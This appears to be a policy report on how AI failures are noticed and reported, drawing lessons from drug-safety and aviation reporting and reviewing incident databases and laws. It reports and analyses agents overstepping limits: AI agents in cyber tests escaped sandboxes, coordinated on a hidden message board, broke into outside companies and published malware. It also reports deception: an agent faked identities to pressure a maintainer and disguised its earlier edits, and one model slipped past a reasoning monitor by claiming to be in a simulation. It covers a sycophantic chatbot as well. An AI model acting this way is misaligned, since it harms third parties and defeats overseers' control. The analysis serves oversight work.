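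*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* shows these distortions by comparing a year of German reports with cases that researchers recorded systematically in hospital emergency departments. Older patients made up 10.8 per cent of the reported cases but 27.3 per cent of the emergency cases. People often reported new drugs and drugs in the news. Similarly, a central collector would probably receive more reports about the latest chatbot than about an old scoring program in a benefits office.

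Even an expert's opinion about a single case can be wrong. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide. Doctors who did not know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those five patients had been taking a placebo.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed on the same approach, and United had warned only its own pilots. The crash led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to set up what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

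The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think made flying less safe, including near collisions. The system excludes accidents and crimes from its protections, so it mostly collects near misses and hazards. According to NASA, its analysts include retired controllers, mechanics and pilots, and none may hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

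The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects the people who report. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA uses the strip if it has questions, then returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. NASA also removes details that could identify anyone else involved. The FAA promises not to ask for these reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents.

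Reporters can also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of their mistake in some other way. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years;
- they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

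The pilots' association AOPA writes in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file a report to get this waiver. This is good evidence that protection gives people a reason to report, but it doesn't show how many more reports result. The waiver may also affect what people report. A pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace has much more to gain from filing than one who notices a confusing runway sign.

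The number of reports NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives doesn't show what share of reportable events reaches it. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*, NASA expected more than 100,000 reports in 2023 and saw the increase as a good sign. But air traffic was recovering from the pandemic, and airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their own systems, either of which could have raised the total. Nobody can tell whether people became more willing to report without knowing how many reportable events took place.

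The FAA believes that using NASA as a go-between increases reporting, but its circular includes no test of this. A convincing test would compare similar groups of staff with and without protection and use flight data to find events that neither group reported.

The evidence for making reports easier to send is more direct. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* (Alruwaili, Abu-Huwaij and Khaleel, 2026) is a study of a 200-bed hospital in Saudi Arabia. Each month, the hospital's pharmacy labelled about 6,000 dispensed medicines with codes that patients could scan to open a reporting form. The hospital also trained staff and ran a public campaign. It received 11 drug-reaction reports in the four months before these changes and 156 in the four months after they began.

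Patients and the public sent a third of the later reports, so reports from staff must also have risen steeply. The study had no control group, lasted only a few months and could not separate the effects of the codes, the training and the campaign. But a fourteenfold increase is hard to explain by chance, and it happened without any promise of immunity. A deployer could try something similar by putting a "report a problem" button beside every AI answer.

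### Sending the question to the data

The FDA's Sentinel network gets around under-reporting by searching records that already exist. Congress called for such a system in 2007, the FDA began a pilot called Mini-Sentinel two years later, and the full system started in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own patient data but arrange it in a common format. A central team writes a program to answer a question, such as how often new users of a drug have a stroke. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and returns summary results, which the central team combines.

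With Mini-Sentinel, no doctor has to suspect the drug or fill in a form, and the data include how many people took it. This helped after the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, but the Mini-Sentinel data showed that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had probably seen less reason to report bleeding from warfarin because they had long known about the risk. A larger FDA study of older patients later gave a more complete answer, finding that dabigatran caused more bleeding in the stomach and gut than warfarin but less in the brain.

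Sentinel can find only harm that someone has recorded, usually as a diagnosis on an insurance claim. When codes match the harm poorly, they can miss most of it, as the 5.8 per cent result for billing codes in Classen and colleagues' study shows. A broader set of codes identified 46.6 per cent of harmed patients at the same hospital, but also wrongly flagged about one in ten unharmed patients. The central team also has to know what to look for, although the FDA has tried methods that scan many diagnoses at once.

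### Which lessons apply to AI

Hospital staff often failed to report harm because they did not think of it as an incident, and AI users will probably do the same. Someone who corrects a fact that a chatbot invented is likely to see this as ordinary editing. Harm may also be harder to attribute to AI than to a medicine, because patients usually know which medicines they have taken, while people often cannot tell that AI affected a decision about them.

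The reporting ratio could help compare AI products, but it needs standard categories of failure, the name of the product and plenty of reports. The AI Incident Database's 362 incidents in 2025 are very few to divide among dozens of models and types of failure. Developers also change their models often, whereas a drug keeps the same composition. If 20 reports about one product were spread evenly over ten versions, each version would have two, which is below the usual minimum of three.

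Aviation's bargain works partly because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so it can promise not to. Most people who use AI at work have no such licence and are more afraid of their employer. In the West Midlands case, those who knew about the unauthorised use of Copilot did not tell the chief constable at first. A central body could not have protected them from discipline, but the force could have promised not to punish staff who quickly admitted an honest mistake. An oversight officer is well placed to arrange such a promise. A neutral body like NASA could be more useful to deployers that want to share failures without giving evidence to a regulator.

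Near misses would also need a narrower definition in AI than in aviation. Pilots seldom come close to a collision and usually know when they have, but AI users may catch several wrong answers in a morning. A collector that asked users to report all of them would soon have more reports than it could read. It could, for example, ask only for unauthorised actions that someone reversed in time.

Sentinel's approach may suit AI better than voluntary reporting does, because a deployer can log every session automatically, while a medical record contains only what someone wrote down. A central body could ask all 200 deployers in the earlier example to search their logs for one kind of failure. If the search caught 40 per cent of the 100 failures, it would find 40 cases a year, compared with one report every two years under the original assumptions. Even if it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 sound sessions,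 staff would have only about 1,040 sessions a year to check, or roughly five per deployer. The body would also know the total number of sessions searched, 10 million, which it would need to calculate a rate.

The insurers in Sentinel already kept coded records to pay claims. AI deployers have no common format for logs, and some may not keep any. Deployers would also need staff to run the search and check the results, and many small hospitals lack such staff even for the models they have bought. Tools that employees use without permission would probably be missing from the logs, so such a search could easily have missed the invented West Ham match.

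## What AI incident reports show

Anyone comparing AI failures across organisations has to use public incident databases until deployers can search their logs in a common format. These databases take most of their cases from the news, so they usually omit failures that no journalist has reported.

### How a failure gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84 per cent of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received. Most contributors read an article about a failure and pass it on, though some also use keyword alerts and searches. Human editors then decide whether the article describes a distinct incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database also runs a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

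The OECD's monitor is largely automated. A news service supplies groups of articles that seem to cover the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The models also include general articles that describe no particular incident, such as features on the dangers of chatbots.

The table gives an example of a likely loss at each of the six stages in Mengesha and colleagues' funnel, based on the biases they describe.

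| Stage | A failure likely to drop out |
|---|---|
| Detection | Slow harm that no victim notices |
| Attribution | A biased decision that looks like an ordinary refusal |
| Recording | Harm in a place where no institution keeps a record |
| Disclosure | A case that a company or a security service wants to keep quiet |
| Capture | A story in a language that few contributors read |
| Scope | A near miss, if the database counts only actual harm |

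A fatal crash involving a driverless car usually passes every stage, because investigators record it, the software's role is clear and reporters cover it. A biased algorithm has a moderate chance of passing them all, and may come to light only through a lawsuit or an academic survey. Attribution and recording often happen inside the deployer, where an oversight officer can improve them, while capture and scope depend on the central collector. Mengesha and colleagues do not quantify the losses at each stage, so it is unclear which stage would be most worth fixing.

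### A rising count and a falling rate

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD monitor for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but most were duplicates or general articles. After removing these, the researchers had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

Their separate estimate, based mainly on figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT, suggests that US users sought support over self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbots replied badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. The number of conversations with bad replies rose, but their share fell from 60 to about 33 per cent. Someone who looked only at the monitor would have seen a nearly tenfold increase and probably concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

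The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots have similar users and give similar replies, and it relies on OpenAI's own judgement of which replies were acceptable. When the researchers allowed for errors in the inputs, their model gave 59 per cent weight to the rate falling as use grew and 10 per cent to it rising, with the rest too uncertain to classify. Even so, one developer's data revealed far more about this failure than either database did, because OpenAI could count the conversations without a journalist having to hear about them first.

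### Who or what raises the alarm

A company's internal records can show who noticed a failure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 and compared them with incidents in the company's other cloud services.

| | Generative AI | Other cloud services |
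|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that automated monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

In the study, people's reports about generative AI services were more often genuine than the monitors' alerts, whereas for other services the monitors' alerts were genuine slightly more often. The study does not separate customers' reports from those of Microsoft's own engineers. Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from tools designed for other kinds of service, and 45.9 per cent of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. The gap between reports and alerts may well have narrowed since early 2024.

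Most of these incidents had little to do with unsafe behaviour. Of the severe ones the researchers examined closely, about half involved slow or degraded service and 35.7 per cent involved failed deployments. Only 14.5 per cent involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a faulty content filter. Users often reported the invalid output, so people's share may be higher for that kind of failure, but the study gives no figure for it. The data also came from a single company, which withheld the absolute numbers. Incidents that neither a person nor a monitor noticed never entered the records, so 38.3 per cent is a share of detected incidents only.

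In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) studied publicly known failures. Of 36 incidents with verifiable sources, such as court documents and company reports, 19 set off no monitoring alert and were discovered through audits, manual reviews or complaints. All four infrastructure failures were discovered faster than those 19, but eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures set off no alert.

In one of Bajaj's examples, developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 discovered after about a week, through posts on developer forums, that its behaviour had changed without an announcement. An officer at one company might have blamed the company's own instructions to the model, but people on a forum could see that others had the same problem.

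Bajaj's figure of 53 per cent is weak evidence of how often alarms fail. Bajaj chose the cases and decided alone which were silent. A second person checked 20 of the cases, but only for the type of failure. Five of the 19 silent cases were failures of evaluation, which Bajaj defines as silent. Without that type, the figure falls to 14 of 31, or 45 per cent. The cases also lean towards lawsuits and severe harm, and they include the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software.

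Some of the silent cases happened where no monitor was in place to raise an alarm. A New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and nothing in the lawyer's process checked whether they existed. Bajaj thinks that for several types of failure, an additional monitor could have caught most of the silent cases. An officer with the authority to install such monitors could therefore help catch these failures.

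Despite their limits, both studies suggest that automated alarms are better at catching a system that stops running than one that keeps running but gives bad answers. To find bad answers, an officer would need to have staff and customers who know where to send a complaint, or to regularly check a sample of outputs.

### What the records omit

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 public incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. It attributed 59 per cent mainly to how organisations deployed, designed or governed the system, 22 per cent to misuse and 15 per cent to technical failures in the model.

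At face value, this favours local oversight, because a test of the model alone would miss most of these problems. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detection system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A central tester could have measured how often the system makes that mistake, but the harm also depended on the local procedure, which did not require a person to confirm the alert before police responded.

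The percentages are provisional. Two coders agreed only moderately on the causes, scoring 0.67 on a measure where researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. They could also assign only one main cause to each incident. Journalists may find it easier to describe how a school used a system than to work out what was wrong with the model, which would inflate the share of incidents attributed to use.

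The dataset cannot show who detected these failures, because Jiao and colleagues did not record the reporting channel. An incident might have become known through a journalist, a regulator, a complaint to a school or the company itself. They also did not record the developer, the deployer or the country, so nobody can use the data to check whether organisations with an oversight officer found failures sooner, or whether one product caused a large share of the incidents. None of the accounts came directly from a child, and in 112 cases the researchers could not classify the harm to the individual from the available reports.

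Jiao and colleagues want future versions to include the channel. They argue that it would be a problem if investigative journalism turned out to be the main channel, because society would then be relying on a few specialist reporters.

### Estimating the failures on neither list

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two lists. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count wild animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many animals in the next catch are marked.

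Suppose one list contains 200 AI failures and another contains 150, with 60 on both. The first list includes 60 of the 150 failures on the second, or 40 per cent. If the lists are independent, the first list should also include about 40 per cent of all failures, so the total is about 500:

*estimated total = (first list × second list) / failures on both = (200 × 150) / 60 = 500*

Together, the lists contain 290 different failures, which leaves about 210 on neither. Allowing for chance, the total would probably be between about 420 and 580.

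Researchers could use the same arithmetic to compare oversight officers with a central safety body. If officers had compiled the first list and the central body the second, the officers would have found about 40 per cent of all failures and the central body about 30 per cent.

The method works only if being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor don't meet this condition because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, they probably share many news sources. Suppose 1,000 failures happened and newspapers covered 400 of them. If the two lists take 200 and 150 cases at random from those 400, about 75 will be on both, and the formula will estimate a total of about 400. It leaves out the other 600 failures because they had no chance of appearing on either list.

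Differences in record-keeping can raise the estimate instead. If a researcher failed to recognise 15 of the 60 shared cases because the lists described them differently, the estimate would rise from 500 to 667. A near miss that qualifies for only one of the databases would also reduce the overlap.

A better pair of lists would come from different ways of finding failures. An officer could read the logs of a random sample of sessions, and the deployer could compare the failures the officer finds with users' complaints about the same sessions. The officer would have to read the logs without knowing which sessions had led to complaints, or the lists would not be independent.

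### Who must report, and how fast

A legal duty to report could reveal failures that journalists never hear about. The table lists the main duties in the EU, California and New York. The EU applies the term "systemic risk" to the most capable general-purpose models, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
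| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers, with a related duty on deployers | National authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
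| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | New York State | 72 hours |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the New York deadline and reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's law has been in force since January 2026. In the EU, a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus requires some developers of high-risk systems to report to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

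Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and broadly resembles the other two state laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might find an incident that a developer noticed but did not report, which would stay hidden if the law only set a reporting deadline.

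The EU reporting duty for high-risk systems is the most relevant to oversight officers. Schwab and colleagues say all of the EU's reporting duties fall on developers, while Mengesha and colleagues include deployers of high-risk systems. They differ because the article that sets the deadlines covers developers, and another article requires deployers to alert the developer and the authorities to a serious incident. California and New York place their duties on a small number of developers, so their laws do not require a hospital or housing office that uses a frontier model to report the model's failures.

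The laws also cover little besides actual harm. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) must be reported only if someone dies or is injured as a result. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the state later adopted California's definition.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that a developer may know that someone has stolen its model's weights, or that the model has helped a user with a weapon, but may never learn about the resulting harm because it happens outside the developer's systems. The paper proposes escalating such cases before anyone is hurt if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the result.

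The one exception in California and New York is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the developer may have to report even if nobody is hurt. But neither state's law nor the EU AI Act contains a general duty to report near misses, which make up much of what pilots send to NASA. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does define near misses, but the developer decides whether one seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, and therefore whether anyone else hears about it.

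### Reports on one organisation at a time

Outside the United States and China, many governments impose no duty to report AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions requiring or recommending some kind of AI incident report across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but eight jurisdictions had none. Nineteen of the 27 stated no consequence for failing to report. India deliberately left penalties out of its plans for a national AI incident database to encourage people to use it. This resembles the protection American pilots receive when they report to NASA.

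Several governments route AI incidents through systems built for data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime. Regulators already know how to run these systems, but an AI failure may go unreported if it doesn't leak data, interrupt a service or involve a suspicious payment. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority partly solved this by telling firms to report suspicions arising from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

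Each duty that Schwab and colleagues found only requires an organisation to report on what it controls. A developer reports on its own model, a deployer on its own use and an online platform on its own service. None of the duties requires anyone to pool reports from different developers or compare failures across models. If the same fault appeared in five companies' models, all five could comply with the law and no authority would have to look for the pattern.

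An authority could still compare the reports it receives, but it might not receive all of them. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different bodies, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish them. Some financial regulations require firms to group their own incidents and look for common causes, but Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent in any of the AI provisions they studied.

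The paper found a similar gap in who should detect violations. Of 127 provisions that prohibit certain AI systems or uses, 56 per cent do not address how anyone would detect a breach. Among the rest, only 14 per cent, or about eight provisions, name a monitor other than the regulated organisation.

Incidents may also go unreported even where there is a duty to report them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sensibly assesses the duty and actual reporting separately. Its criteria for incident reporting include a legal duty, an official channel, and whether officials have published records of specific incidents since 2024.

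### Collecting reports from users

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting reports directly from the people an AI system affects. Each scheme would cover one system, such as a chatbot or a bank's loan algorithm. An administrator would combine the reports as they came in and act if they revealed a problem. Because the reports would concern the same system, they would be easier to compare than the assorted news stories in an incident database.

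Something like this happened informally in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users posted examples of the chatbot flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. About a week later, OpenAI withdrew the update. Its pre-release checks had missed the problem, and no single complaint could have shown how widespread it was.

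Social media worked well here because the examples were funny or shocking and almost anyone could produce one. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but these accounts did not lead to a similar public response from OpenAI. Dai and colleagues suspect that one reason was that a pattern is harder to see in long personal stories than in thousands of similar posts. The problem was also harder to fix because OpenAI could not simply undo one update.

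Combining reports can also show who is at risk. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of reports in the US vaccine database helped show that younger men were the group at higher risk. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. That may help the customer, but outside researchers had to find the patterns across complaints.

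Who runs a reporting scheme affects what it can achieve. A developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore or conceal a bad result. An outside group can publish its findings or support a lawsuit, but may know little beyond what the reports contain. A deployer falls between them. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a hospital system collects clinicians' reports on an AI tool that writes appointment notes. If the tool often makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and press the supplier to fix the tool. An oversight officer could run such a scheme, and a central body could combine the results from many hospitals.

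The proposal has serious weaknesses, most of which Dai and colleagues acknowledge. People may not know the scheme exists or may find it too much trouble, just as most drug reactions go unreported. Others may flood it with false reports. Groups may also report at different rates. If one group makes up 30 per cent of a bank's loan applicants but sends in half of the complaints, its members complain about 2.3 times as often as other applicants. The algorithm may treat them worse, or they may be more willing to complain. One method that Dai and colleagues describe deals with this by assuming a limit on how much reporting rates can differ, so its conclusions depend on whether that assumption is right.

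Even a clear result may not lead a company to change its system. In a Mozilla study, volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and the study found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. Outside groups also struggle to keep such projects going. Many depend on foundation grants, and UberCheats, a browser extension that checked Uber drivers' pay, no longer exists. A publicly funded central body might last longer.

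## Who noticed first: failures reconstructed from 2025 and 2026

Incident databases seldom record who first noticed a failure, but in 2026 several organisations published detailed accounts of failures involving AI agents they were running. Each account helps show what the first sign was, who or what noticed it, who recognised that an AI system was responsible, how long that took, and what stopped the failure. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects most of the 2026 cases to see whether theories about human rule-breaking fit AI agents, and is a useful guide to the organisations' own reports.

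### Users and a flattering chatbot

The GPT-4o case of April 2025 is the simplest. Users noticed the flattery that OpenAI's checks had missed. They knew they were talking to ChatGPT, so they immediately attributed it to AI. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

Users could compare their experiences online, and OpenAI could reverse the change for everyone. An oversight officer at a firm that used ChatGPT might have noticed the flattery as early as anyone else, but could only have warned staff and complained to OpenAI. A central tester could have caught it earlier if OpenAI had shared the update and the tester had thought to measure flattery.

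### OpenAI's agents and three early warnings

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training and testing models in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to limit what the models could reach. The models, acting as agents, could install software through an internal package server. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day, and the agents gradually came to use the server as a message board.

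The starting date depends on what counts as the first sign. Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by two OpenAI employees, traced the breach to 7 May. OpenAI's later report describes a file that agents wrote to the server on 20 April and a failed attempt to get online on 8 May.

An internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using the message board and that agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the team's warning did not lead to an adequate response.

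On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws, and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. Detection had worked up to that point, since the on-call staff knew that AI agents were causing the problem, but they advised that the test could continue.

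Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the server offline. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents had been using a message board, even though OpenAI's own responders had identified it on 27 June.

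By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Some of them searched Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, for answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed login credentials and unknown security flaws to break into its production systems. They ran commands on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

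### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's AI-based system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion. But Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the system failed to rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call team. The agents had spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend timing had slowed its response.

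On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the system used or who was running it. The company had used AI tools to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run itself. An oversight officer who plans to use AI to investigate incidents should check beforehand that the model will analyze attack logs.

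OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI had known for 12 days that its agents had taken over its package server, but nobody had connected the takeover to the incident at Hugging Face.

The alert that began OpenAI's full response came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. Other agent activity, directed at OpenAI's own systems rather than Hugging Face, had triggered it. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

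On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials, and realised that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note.

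Each company held evidence that the other needed. A central body could have matched the evidence sooner if both had sent it technical details, but OpenAI had little legal reason to report the events of 5 July, which had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

### Would a better monitor have stopped it?

OpenAI believes that its current monitor, which reads the reasoning text that models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have helped, but staff had already received warnings two weeks before the breach and again six days before it. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff should have stopped the test on 27 June, because they had confirmed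 that the alert was genuine.

OpenAI also plans to specify who can end a test and which teams must take part in the response. A named oversight officer could serve the same purpose at a deployer, provided colleagues passed on warnings and the officer had the authority to stop a system.

Lemieux and Abouzeid estimate that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Over five days, the agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages. Some agents refused to join, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". A person or monitor reading these messages could have recognised the problem without knowing anything about the security flaws involved.

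### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each one, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

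In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

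The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. PyPI's automated security systems detected the malicious package and removed it after about an hour, but, as in the West Midlands case, detecting the problem did not reveal that AI was involved.

Anthropic could find the incidents quickly because it had kept the transcripts. They contained clear evidence, including reasoning in all four Opus 4.7 runs where the model recognised that the target was real. Anthropic concedes in its account that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

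Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. The AI agent Anthropic relied on to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set from runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering records for METR, an independent AI evaluator, so METR's review helped reveal the failure before METR received the records.

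Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

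When one Claude model reviews another, both can also fail for the same reason. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody real was at risk. The monitors caught the other incidents, and Anthropic's separate live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

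Working out why the models had acted this way took longer than finding the incidents. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had described the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

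Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Once someone has found the first example of a rare failure, a developer or central tester can learn much more about it through simulation, although a simulation may not predict exactly what a model would do against a real target.

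### The UK institute's tests reach real people

The UK AI Security Institute's incident began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. From 25 to 28 July, AI agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

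In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The agent also sent messages and files to other people. A member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

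On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious code, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor designed to watch these tests as they happened, so the agents had been active for up to three days before the alert.

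Someone outside AISI probably noticed first. The agent was still running when it responded to the public challenge, and AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, so the challenge must have come before the alert or less than an hour after it. But an outsider looking at a suspicious account could not easily have known that it belonged to an agent in a British government test. AISI could tell quickly because it knew what was running on its machines. It later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

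This division also appeared in the PyPI incident, where an outside system noticed the malware but only Anthropic had the records to attribute it. An officer inside the organisation running an agent is well placed to trace a complaint to that agent, but the complaint must first reach the officer, and the person making it may not know whom to contact.

### A denominator, and a new source of danger

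Because AISI set the number of runs itself, it could report how often the agents had gone beyond their task:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of all runs and 21 per cent of those with Mythos 5. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not comparable because AISI's agents all had internet access, while Anthropic's total covered runs in which a model could have obtained it.

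AISI's rates are also less precise than they look. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used what it had left, so the runs were not fully independent. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. For the five models with no recorded incidents, 44 runs are too few to rule out an average rate of about 7 per cent.

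AISI, the central body, had created the exposure that its test measured. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. OpenAI had already told the public about its own agents when these runs began. A central tester also runs AI agents, so it needs someone with the power to stop a test to oversee how it uses them.

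No known harm resulted, partly because the maintainer and the member of the public were careful. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### Whether the model knew its targets were real

AISI was unsure how far Mythos 5 had recognised that its targets were real people, according to passages Willison quotes from AISI's technical report. In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why the model had pursued the attack.

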